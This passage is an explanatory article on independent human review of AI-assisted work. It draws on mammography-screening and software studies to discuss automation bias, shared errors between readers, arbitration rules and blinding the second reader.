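# Independent human review of AI-assisted work

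## Why AI-assisted work is sent to a second person

Independent human review of AI-assisted work means that a second person reads a diagnosis, program, text or decision that someone else produced with an AI's help, and can stop or change it before anyone uses it. Before AI, breast-screening programmes already had two people read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), software teams had a colleague read each change to a program, and publishers employed editors. Now the first reader, usually the person who did the work, often judges it with an AI's answer already on the screen, and may adopt a mistake they would not have made alone. The second reader then has to catch a mistake that the AI made and a colleague missed.

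German breast screening shows how AI assistance, a second reader and arbitration fit together. Between July 2021 and February 2023, radiologists at 12 screening sites could choose, for each examination, whether to read with an AI system called Vara MG. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened to 461,818 women. If the first radiologist sees nothing suspicious in a mammogram to which the software has given a very high score, an alert appears with an outline around the region in question. The outline is the closest the software comes to giving a reason. The radiologist may look again, accept the suggestion and change the verdict. A second radiologist, reading the same four images with or without the software, may see nothing. One suspicious verdict is enough to send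 the case to a consensus conference, where the two readers and a head radiologist decide whether to invite the woman back for more tests. This last step is arbitration, in which a third person or a panel settles the case, usually because two readers disagree.

At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 of the women. The alert appeared in 2,233 of their examinations, and radiologists accepted it in 1,077. Of these women, 541 came back for tests and 204 had breast cancer. The later steps therefore dropped about half of the alerts that radiologists had accepted, and another 337 women had tests that found no cancer. Eisemann and colleagues, who include staff of the company behind Vara, write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have gone unnoticed. That probably overstates the benefit a little, since the other radiologist might have flagged some of them without the alert.

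### Two ways of sharing a mistake

An AI-reinforced error is a mistake that an AI made or endorsed and that its user then accepted. Its usual cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it against other available information. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong instruction or suggestion, as when a lawyer pastes an invented precedent into a brief. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a lawyer overlooks a real precedent that favors the other side because the AI's summary left it out.

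Omissions are harder to see, because nothing on the page looks wrong. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten readers from the breast-screening programme of Britain's National Health Service read 60 mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. An eye tracker also recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on those images. But on the 14 cases that the AI had marked falsely, readers gave the correct all-clear more often with the AI (39%) than without it (21%). Both changes suggest that readers recalled fewer women the second time, so part of the lost sensitivity may come from a general reluctance to recall in that round, and not only from the missing marks.

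The German software creates another way radiologists could miss cancers, because it also tags some examinations as "normal". Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these, compared with 30 seconds on examinations with no tag or alert. They still found 20 cancers in the examinations tagged "normal", but the study could not yet show how many they missed.

### The user as a check

The obvious safeguard against a wrong suggestion is the person who receives it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how well that safeguard works. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing and sorting breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI, but the researchers had prepared them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the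 radiologists grounds to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the work. Even this group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Experience helped most when the false suggestion was too high. In those cases, inexperienced readers scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias and very experienced readers scored 1.2.

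These figures are easy to over-interpret. Dratsch and colleagues compared readings made with right and wrong AI suggestions, not readings made with and without AI, so the gap combines the help of a correct suggestion with the harm of a wrong one. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment shows that radiologists at every level of experience can be misled by wrong suggestions, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

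Language models produce a similar effect in a different kind of task. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using and critically evaluating AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Because the researchers planted the errors, the result measures how physicians respond to bad advice, and a better model would not change it. Sánchez points out that the trial cannot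 show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group.

Scepticism about AI may not protect people either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports experiments in which an incorrect AI classification of patients swayed most physicians' treatment decisions, whatever they thought of AI in general or of that system's reliability. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians given the same wrong advice lost about as much accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. A colleague who is shown the first reader's answer may therefore be swayed by an error in it instead of correcting it.

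### What second readers do

In screening, two readers examine the same images, and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Programmes watch for two kinds of failure, false alarms (recalls that find nothing) and interval cancers (cancers that cause symptoms after a clear result and before the next screening). In a meeting abstract, *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, Robinson and Johnston (2024) say that double reading without arbitration finds 6% to 15% more cancers than a single reader but leads to more recalls. Arbitration is meant to reduce those recalls. In one British unit, the two readers disagreed about 815 women over two years. Consensus meetings recalled 312 of them, of whom 40 had cancer.

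Arbitration rules vary between screening centres. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied two London centres. One arbitrates only disagreements over recall, while the other also arbitrates recalls on which both readers agree. Neither centre arbitrates mammograms that both readers passed. A cancer that both readers miss therefore passes through review unflagged and is found, if at all, as an interval cancer or at a later screening.

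Code review is less formal. A programmer submits a proposed change to a program, called a pull request. A colleague reads the changed lines, leaves comments, asks for corrections and then approves or rejects the change, often while automated tests run on it. If the two cannot agree, whoever is responsible for that part of the program usually decides. The reviewer nearly always starts from the author's solution, because that is what they are reviewing.

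An editor reads a manuscript for sense, accuracy and language, and sends queries back to the author. A cite-checker, a role most familiar from law, has the narrower job of looking up every source in a text to confirm that it exists, that it is quoted correctly, and that it supports the sentence that relies on it. This method is strong because the checker looks outside the text. An invented court case can read as smoothly as a real one, but a search in a legal database tells them apart.

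### Three meanings of "independent"

People call all of these readings independent, and the word covers at least three different things.

Independent review often means only that a different person does the reading. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists read mammograms of 220 women on which a first reader, either another radiologist or an AI, had already drawn boxes around anything suspicious. The second readers could delete the boxes or add their own, but they started from the first reader's answer. In 52 readings the first reader had missed a cancer, and in 32 of those the second reader missed it too. The study had no comparison group that read without the boxes, so the boxes may or may not have caused these misses.

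Independent review elsewhere means a blinded reading, in which the second reader does not see the first reader's answer. This is an improvement, but it can leave in place a source of error that both readers share. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, ran a full double reading, with consensus discussions, on 758 mammograms from Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden. Half came from women with cancer. The radiologists worked first without AI and, six weeks later, with it. The second reader never saw the first reader's verdict, but in the later round both readers and the pair who settled the flagged cases all saw the same AI score and markers. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had caught without it, and caught 16 that they had missed. After seeing the AI's output, first readers withdrew 66 flags, 25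 of them on women with cancer, and the blinded second reader withdrew 102, 32 of them on women with cancer. However, the number of healthy women who were correctly cleared rose from 255 to 326 out of 379.

A reading is strictly independent when the second reader is equally likely to miss an error whether or not the first reader missed it. Blinding removes one cause of shared errors, but two readers may still use the same AI, have the same training and blind spots, or face a tumour so faint that almost anyone would overlook it. In the German study, for example, both radiologists used the AI viewer for 107,769 women, 41% of those in the AI group. The harm from such overlap depends on the probability that both readers miss the same error.

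### The dispute over the second reader

When an AI and its user share an error, a second human reader may still catch it. There are three common views on how often this happens and what it depends on.

One view is that a second human is necessary. Germany's binding screening guideline requires two readers, and legal duties of human review reflect a similar view of automated decisions. The argument is that people differ, so one person sees what another overlooks. Double reading finds extra cancers, which supports this argument, but Robinson and Johnston's figure describes the benefit of adding a human reader and does not isolate mistakes that the first reader made because of an AI.

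Others regard the second reading as mostly a formality, approving a decision the user has already made with the machine. Kahn and colleagues recall the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system (not an AI) led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Prosecutions involve many people, yet people kept trusting the software despite substantial evidence against it. Research on two-person cockpit crews also raises doubt about whether a second person helps.

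The remaining answer is that automated tests, a database search or an AI second reader would check the work better than a second person. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* gives optimistic figures for the AI reader. In a simulation with data from NHS screening services, replacing the second reader with an AI cut reading time by 32% and raised cancer detection by 17.7%.

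Warren and colleagues tested the same replacement of the second reader with AI, using the records of 45,602 women and 22 human readers as arbitrators. Accuracy was no worse than with two human readers, and the number of human screen readings fell by half. But arbitrations rose from 3,449 to 5,283, and the arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women whom it had correctly flagged for recall. Most of these cancers were found only later, between screenings or at the next round. The arbitrators had some reason to doubt the AI, because it had marked the wrong spot in 36 of the 84 cases with a known tumour location. Even with AI as the second reader, the outcome still depended on whether people could tell when its advice was right.

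## How many errors a second reader can catch

A second reading is most useful when the two readers miss different errors. If each reader misses 20% of the errors, and they miss them independently, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the errors.

This calculation usually overestimates how many errors a second reader will catch, even when the readers never speak to each other, because an error that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for the next.

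### Why two readers miss the same errors

Take a single error, and call the first reader's chance of missing it p1 and the second reader's chance p2. If they read separately, the chance that both miss this particular error is p1 × p2. Averaging that product over all the errors gives the share that passes both readers. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

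share passing both = E[p1 × p2] = E[p1] × E[p2] + Cov(p1, p2)

where E stands for the average over all errors. The covariance measures how far p1 and p2 rise and fall together from one error to the next. If the errors that give the first reader trouble also tend to give the second reader trouble, it is positive, and more errors pass than simple multiplication predicts.

Now suppose 80% of the errors are easy and each reader misses 5% of them, while the other 20% are hard and each reader misses 80% of them. Each reader still misses 20% of all errors.

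| Errors | Share of all errors | Chance that one reader misses them | Pass the first reader | Pass both readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 5% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Hard | 20% | 80% | 16% | 12.8% |
| Total | 100% | 20% | 20% | 13% |

So 13% of errors get past both readers, not the 4% expected if their misses were uncorrelated, and the covariance is the difference of 9 percentage points. The second reader misses 13 of the 20 errors that the first reader missed, a conditional miss rate of 65%. The rate is this high because hard errors were a fifth of the original errors but are four-fifths of those the first reader missed. The second reader is no less skilled than before, and neither reader has seen the other's answer.

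The covariance can also be negative. Suppose half of the errors in a report are in its arithmetic and half are in its citations. An accountant misses 5% of the arithmetic errors and 35% of the citation errors, and a librarian does the reverse. Each misses 20% overall, but they both miss only 1.75%. Two such accountants would both miss 6.25%. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) works out this more general case for computer programs and shows that writing the programs by different methods makes it less likely that several fail at once.

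### Programs written separately

The model comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the output most of them produce. The system should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) asked what must be true for the programs to fail independently.

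In the model, each program corresponds to a reader and each input to an error in the work under review. For each input, some share of programmers would write a program that gets it wrong. Two programs picked at random fail together at a rate equal to the average, across inputs, of the square of that share. This equals the rate for independent failures only if the share is the same for practically every input. Otherwise, the variance of the share adds to the joint failures, just as the covariance does for two readers who find the same errors hard to catch.

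Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two similar coins. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the condition is chosen at random before both are tossed. Each coin lands tails half of the time overall. Neither affects the other, but both land tails with probability 0.26, not 0.25, because they are tossed under the same condition.

Even a gap that small can matter greatly when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations of programs, an average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would cut the failure rate more than 100,000-fold. With the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed, the vote cuts the rate about 100-fold, and getting it below one in a billion takes seventeen programs instead of five.

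The best-known test followed in 1986, in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more cases and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

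Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But on 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would imply only about 127 such cases, roughly a tenth as many. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer covered only one of these cases. Even the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others.

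Knight and Leveson thought the programs might share mistakes because some parts of the problem were harder for everyone, or because compilers and tests removed the unusual mistakes and left the common ones. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct. They also warned that their result came from one small program and did not make N-version programming useless.

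A repetition with AI coding agents supports both the finding and the warning. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to a range of agents and tested the 48 programs that passed the initial screen. They counted 429 joint failures where independence predicted about 115. Even so, a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures in a million cases from 387 to 131. Shared errors make an additional check less valuable, but they seldom make it worthless. (For voting among programs from different AI models, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, put the gain at a little under half of what independence would allow.)

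### A rule of thumb from nuclear safety

Someone planning a review rarely knows how difficulty varies across errors. Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have a similar problem, because they need the probability that an operator who fails at one task also fails at the next. They usually use THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, from Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. An analyst picks one of five levels of dependence between the tasks and applies its formula to p, the probability of failure if the tasks were independent. For a second reader, p is the ordinary miss rate and the result is the conditional miss rate. With p = 0.2 for both readers, the formulas give the following conditional miss rates.

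| Dependence | Formula | Conditional miss rate | Errors that pass both readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 20% | 4% |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 31% | 6.3% |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 60% | 12% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% |

Each formula is a weighted average of p and certain failure, which gets a weight of one-twentieth at the low level, one-seventh at the moderate level and one-half at the high level. The 65% conditional miss rate in the example with easy and hard errors is slightly above the rate for high dependence. Under high dependence, the second reader misses at least half of what the first reader missed, however small p is. Training the second reader to be generally more careful therefore achieves little unless it also reduces the dependence.

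The weights are guesses. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that the handbook documented no basis for them and recommended revising them once data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for four decades. Yang and Park made a first attempt at revising them, using student operators on a nuclear plant simulator, and estimated weights between 20% and 100% for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials with only one or two double failures, and the pairs are successive actions by the same operator, not one person's check of another's work. The formulas are much more useful for seeing how much dependence could matter than for predicting how a particular pair of readers will perform.

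In the study by Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, second readers who could see the first reader's boxes had a conditional miss rate of 62%, close to THERP's high level.

### Errors that have already persuaded someone

AI-reinforced errors reach the second reader only after the user has accepted them. The user usually notices and removes absurd suggestions, so the errors that remain looked right to at least one person who had a reason to check them. The reviewer therefore sees fewer obvious errors than a random sample of the AI tool's mistakes would contain. A reviewer who knows that the tool makes a mistake in, say, 5% of its answers may not account for this.

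The selection happens twice when an AI endorses a mistake its user made, because the mistake has then got past both of them. If the AI has the same weaknesses as a human reader in the example above, 98% of the errors that get past both are hard, and the next reader misses 79% of all the remaining errors. An AI with different weaknesses would leave a more mixed set of errors, and the next reader would catch more of them.

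*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off in programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. Correcting the easy errors is still worthwhile, but it makes the next check look less effective than it would on uncorrected work.

The strength of the selection depends on why the user accepted the error. If the user approves everything the AI produces without reading it, the second reader receives the full mixture of easy and hard errors and misses only 20% of them. If the user reads half of the work properly and approves the rest unread, the second reader misses 27.5% of the errors that remain. Both conditional miss rates are well below the 65% that follows a careful user, but the share of errors that passes both people is higher. It is 20% when the user reads nothing and 16.5% when the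 user reads half, compared with 13% when the user is careful. A low conditional miss rate can therefore be a sign of a careless first reader, and an organisation that tracks only this number could draw the wrong conclusion.

In the study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, readers caught far more of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark when they worked without the AI than when they used it. Some of the cancers they missed with the AI were therefore not especially hard to see, and a fresh reader working without it would have had a reasonable chance of catching them.

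A second reader who uses the same AI is less likely to catch what the first reader missed, because the same wrong suggestion makes both readers more likely to miss the same errors. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of a DC-10 aircraft whose redundant hydraulic lines all ran through one part of the fuselage, so damage there disabled them all.

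### What second readers added in 99,013 screens

In a Dutch study, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) examined what a second reader contributes in routine work, using 99,013 mammograms taken between July 2013 and January 2015. Two of 13 experienced radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the other's assessment, and the programme recalled a woman if either found something suspicious. The data predate the AI systems in the German and British studies, so they describe ordinary human misses, not errors reinforced by AI.

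| | Recalls | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 2,928 | 616 | 2,312 |
| Added by the second reader | 612 | 82 | 530 |

Adding a second reader raised the number of cancers found by 13%. Each additional cancer took about 1,200 second readings and 7.5 additional recalls, of which 6.5 were false alarms. The first reader needed only 4.8 recalls per cancer. We would expect the second reader's ratio to be worse, since the second reader adds only cases that the first reader judged harmless.

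A screening examination cost €66 in 2014, and less than a tenth of that went to the radiologists. If the two readings cost the same, the second came to less than €3.30 a woman, or about €4,000 for each additional cancer, not counting the cost of testing the women recalled. The benefit is harder to value. Of the 82 cancers, 21 were at the earliest stage and had not invaded the surrounding tissue, and the invasive ones were more often low-grade than those the first reader found. Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that some such cancers might never have caused harm.

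These figures also allow a rough test of whether the two readers' errors were independent. Over the next two years, 162 women developed interval cancers, and the programme found another 6 cancers because the mammographer who took the images had noted something that both radiologists passed. If all of these count as misses, the first reader missed 250 of 866 cancers, or 29%, and the second reader missed 168 of the same 250, or 67%. If the second reader had been as accurate as the first and had missed cancers independently, the second reader would also have missed 29% of those 250.

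But many interval cancers may have been invisible or not yet present when the women were screened. If only a quarter of them were visible, the first reader's miss rate falls to 17% and the second reader's conditional miss rate to 36%, which is still twice as high. If none were visible, the second reader missed only 6 of 88, and there is no sign of dependence. On the other hand, cancers that both readers missed and the next screening round found are not counted, and including them would raise the conditional miss rate. The study establishes what the second reader added, but what both readers missed is much less certain. The same is true of most reviews, because nobody learns about the remaining errors unless they cause trouble later or someone has planted known ones.

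Two features of the Dutch programme also affect the comparison. The two radiologists did not see each other's readings, but both could see the mammographer's opinion, so they were open to the same influence. The first readers also knew that a colleague would read after them. Coolen and colleagues point out that first readers might have read differently without a second reader, so 616 is not necessarily the number a single reader working alone would find.

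### Combining two verdicts

The Dutch programme recalled every woman whom either reader flagged. Other programmes treat disagreements differently, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the second reader's skill. If either reader can flag a case, an error gets through only when both miss it, but every false alarm by either reader counts. If both must flag it, most false alarms disappear, but an error gets through if either reader misses it. Sending disagreements to arbitration gives results between those of the other two rules.

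The example with easy and hard errors can show the size of the trade-off if we add sound work that readers may wrongly flag. Suppose 90% of the sound work looks fine and each reader flags 2% of it, while the other 10% looks odd and each reader flags 32% of it. Each reader then raises false alarms on 5% of sound work overall. Suppose also that a third reader with the same strengths and weaknesses arbitrates disputed cases without knowing which reader flagged them.

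| Rule | Errors missed | Sound work wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reader only | 20% | 5% |
| Either reader can flag | 13% | 8.9% |
| Both readers must flag | 27% | 1.1% |
| A third reader settles disagreements | 18.5% | 2.5% |

A review that requires both readers to flag an error catches fewer errors than a single reader would. Few organisations would adopt this rule on purpose, but some come close to it in practice. If an author can dismiss an editor's query, or a programmer can talk a reviewer out of an objection, an error is corrected only when both people agree that it is one.

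Arbitration by a similar third reader halves the false alarms compared with one reader, but barely reduces the misses. This is because such arbitration amounts to a majority vote. A single reader misses 80% of the hard errors, and a majority of three misses 90% of them, because the one person who notices the problem is usually outvoted. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in programs. Adding more versions makes a wrong majority more likely on inputs that more than half of the programmers would get wrong. An arbitrator who recognised every valid flag could bring the misses down to 13%. No arbitrator could do better, because neither reader will refer an error that both missed.

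The rule for settling disagreements between readers may partly explain why studies disagree about the value of double reading. Coolen and colleagues contrast their results with those of Posso and colleagues, whose programme used consensus and arbitration. Double reading in that programme found about as many cancers as single reading, and Posso and colleagues concluded that it was not cost-effective. The two programmes also differed in the women's ages, the recall rates and the number of screens, so the rule is only one possible cause.

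In the British unit that Robinson and Johnston described, the readers disagreed about 815 women, and consensus meetings led to no recall for 503 of them. The Dutch rule would have required recalling all 503. The meetings spared many women unnecessary tests, but their full harm depends on how many of the 503 had cancer.

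## Hiding the first answer from the second reader

In the worked examples above, two readers missed the same errors without seeing each other's answers, because some errors are hard for everyone. A second reader who can see the first answer is even more likely to repeat its mistakes, because the answer affects where they look and how much evidence they want before they disagree.

### How a visible answer changes a reading

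Radiologists look sooner and longer at a marked spot. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, recorded the gaze of three radiologists who looked for nodules and masses on 180 chest X-rays. (CAD stands for computer-aided detection.) In the first session, many of the images had boxes that the radiologists believed came from an AI. At least two weeks later, they read the same images without boxes. On the 96 images with a correctly marked lesion, they looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer when the box was there. All three found more of these lesions with the boxes.

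The effect on the rest of the image is less clear. These radiologists also covered more of the lungs when the boxes were present, but Matsumoto and colleagues cite a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues in which readers with AI support covered less of the breast. A missing box can also mislead. Twelve of the X-rays showed a lesion but had no box. One radiologist found eight of these lesions in the session without boxes and only two in the session with boxes, while the other two radiologists found slightly more in the session with boxes. These numbers are too small to establish an average effect, but people seem to differ widely in how much they rely on marks.

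The first answer also gives the second reader a reason to doubt their own. The reader in the earlier examples misses 20% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound work. If one item in ten contains an error, an item this reader flags has a 64% chance of containing one, and an item this reader passes has a 2.3% chance. A second reader who knows this should want good evidence before overruling either verdict, and giving the first verdict some weight may well make the second reader more accurate. But the organisation then counts the first opinion twice, because it treats the second verdict as a separate judgment when it is partly based on the first.

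### Blinding in English and Dutch screening

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) is the largest comparison of blinded and unblinded reading. It used the records of 1,119,191 women screened at 43 centres in England between December 2012 and November 2014. The screening software can hide the first reader's opinion and show only the word "Entered". The first opinion was hidden from the second reader for 34% of the women. Every centre sent disagreements to arbitration.

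When the first reader had recalled a woman, blinded second readers disagreed in 38.6% of cases and unblinded ones in 33.0%. When the first reader had not recalled her, the second reader did so in about 1.7% of cases, blinded or not. So seeing a recall seems to have led some second readers to agree, while seeing an all-clear had almost no effect.

One possible reason is that an all-clear only confirms what a screening reader already expects, that the woman is probably healthy, while a recall greatly raises the odds of cancer. In the unblinded group, about 1% of the women had a cancer that screening found or that appeared within three years. Screening found cancer in about 15% of the women whom the first reader recalled, and about 0.3% of the rest had cancer.

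When the second reader copies the first reader's decision to recall a woman, her case usually skips arbitration. Most centres invite a woman back without a further look at her mammograms if both readers recall her. If unblinded second readers had disagreed with recalls as often as blinded ones did, about 2,200 more women would have had their cases arbitrated, and some would have avoided unnecessary tests. Consistent with this, centres recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blinded, a slightly larger share of those recalled had cancer, and the number of cancers found was nearly the same.

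But nobody assigned blinding at random. Fourteen centres nearly always blinded the second reader, 23 hardly ever did, and only six regularly used both methods. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.1% compared with 5.4%), although they had no earlier decision to copy. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the centres may have differed in staff or patients, or that first readers may behave differently when they know a colleague will see their decision. Part of the difference in recalls therefore probably has nothing to do with the second reader, although blinding was also associated with fewer recalls within the six centres that used both methods.

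The difference in disagreement is harder to attribute to something other than blinding. First readers' recalls led to a cancer diagnosis somewhat more often in the blinded group (15.8%) than in the unblinded group (14.5%). If the blinded group's recalls were better founded, second readers in that group should have agreed with them more often, but they agreed less often.

*Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015) had a stronger design but fewer women. It followed 87,487 screening examinations in the south of the Netherlands. The screening programme switched between blinded and unblinded second reading every month, so the comparison does not depend on differences between centres. The programme recalled every woman either reader flagged.

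| | England, first answer visible | England, blinded | Netherlands, first answer visible | Netherlands, blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 4.16% | 3.96% | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screens | 8.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Recalls that found cancer | 20.6% | 22.1% | 23% | 22% |
| Programme sensitivity | 82.6% | 82.4% | 76% | 83% |

In the Dutch programme, blinding raised programme sensitivity, which counts interval cancers as misses, by seven percentage points. False alarms rose from 2.2% to 2.6% of screens. For every 1,000 women, blinding added 4.4 recalls and 0.9 cancers found, or about five recalls for each extra cancer. This is close to the 4.8 recalls per cancer that first readers needed in the later Dutch study by Coolen and colleagues, so the additional recalls found cancer about as often as ordinary ones. The increase in cancers found could be due to chance,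 but the increase in sensitivity, which also reflects a fall in interval cancers, is less likely to be. The region adopted blinded reading for all its screening in 2015, according to *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral*.

Blinding lowered the recall rate in England and raised it in the Netherlands, partly because the two countries had different rules for combining verdicts. An additional disagreement went to arbitration in England but led directly to a recall in the Netherlands.

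The rules do not explain everything, however. Under the Dutch rule, a second reader who copies a recall changes nothing, because the woman would be recalled anyway. Blinding can therefore have raised recalls only if second readers flagged more of the women whom the first reader had passed, or if first readers changed their own behaviour. English second readers flagged such women at the same rate whether or not they were blinded. The two studies' results therefore conflict on whether seeing an all-clear makes second readers less likely to flag a woman. For AI-assisted work, the effect of a visible all-clear matters more than the effect of a visible recall, because when an AI and its user overlook something, the second reader sees an all-clear.

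The influence of a first answer also depends on who gave it. In Scotland, the software initially hides the first opinion, but the second reader can choose to look at it. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 screens that 11 readers had assessed there in pairs. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves, and less often with less experienced ones. The records do not show who looked at the first opinion, so some of this agreement may have other causes. The study found no link between a pair's level of agreement and the number of cancers the pair detected, but the results for individual pairs varied so much that the study could easily have missed one.

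### When the first reader is an AI

In the Strasbourg study by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers let an AI's mistakes through less often than a colleague's. If people simply deferred to whatever answer they saw, and especially to a machine's, they would let the AI's mistakes through at least as often. The study did not test blinding, because its four second readers always saw the first reader's boxes. It randomized whether the boxes came from an AI or from one of five radiologists, and whether the second reader learned which.

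The researchers set the AI to find about as many cancers as the radiologists did, and at that setting it raised many more false alarms. The AI alone was right about 74.0% of the time, and the radiologists who read first were right 84.5% of the time. After the second reading, accuracy was 80.8% for cases that began with the AI and 85.0% for cases that began with a radiologist. (The results section shows that 80.8% is the figure after the second reading, although the abstract gives it as the AI's own accuracy.) The second readers thus improved on the AI's accuracy by almost seven percentage points and on their colleagues' accuracy by half a point.

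Much of this difference arises because the AI left more mistakes to correct. To account for this, Sossavi and colleagues compared cases in which the first reader was equally right or wrong. The odds of a correct final decision were then about twice as high when the first reader was the AI. The advantage came mainly from removing false alarms. Over the whole study, second readers removed 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed. A reader who distrusts an AI can examine and reject each box it draws, but still doesn't know where to look for a cancer it left unmarked.

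The AI's false alarms may also have been easier to recognise than the radiologists' mistakes. Second readers dismissed 63% of the benign macrocalcifications (coarse calcium deposits) that the AI had flagged, but only 21% of the benign masses. Some of the AI's boxes contained only normal tissue. Human readers may reject marks like these because the AI's weaknesses differ from their own, even if they don't distrust machines.

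The effect of disclosure is better evidence about attitudes, because the study randomized which second readers learned the source. When second readers knew that the first reader was an AI, their rate of corrections rose from 13.6% to 19.1%. The paper describes these figures as the proportion of cases in which the second reader corrected an error. "Cases" must mean all readings, because second readers corrected 213 of the 446 first-reader errors, or nearly half. Disclosure also raised the odds that the final decision was correct, so readers were not just overturning more answers at random.

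The second readers' scepticism led them to dismiss 13 correct cancer flags, all from the AI. They knew the source in seven of these cases and did not in six, which suggests that disclosure was not the main cause. All the readers had received a summary of the AI's performance and common failures, and 85 of the 220 women (39%) had cancer, a far larger share than in ordinary screening. Both conditions may have made the readers unusually critical.

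The study also doesn't cover the most common situation in AI-assisted work, in which a colleague accepts an AI's answer and submits it under their own name. The second reader may then trust it as much as they would trust the colleague's own judgment. Disclosing the AI's involvement might restore some of the scepticism seen in Strasbourg, but the study did not test this.

### Seeing the evidence before the answer

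An organisation can delay the first answer until the second reader has looked at the evidence, rather than hide it altogether. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of order on 278 people who rated four products sold by Amazon. Each person saw an AI summary of customer reviews either before or after reading four actual reviews. The researchers had edited the summaries to be clearly positive or negative, so they often contradicted the reviews.

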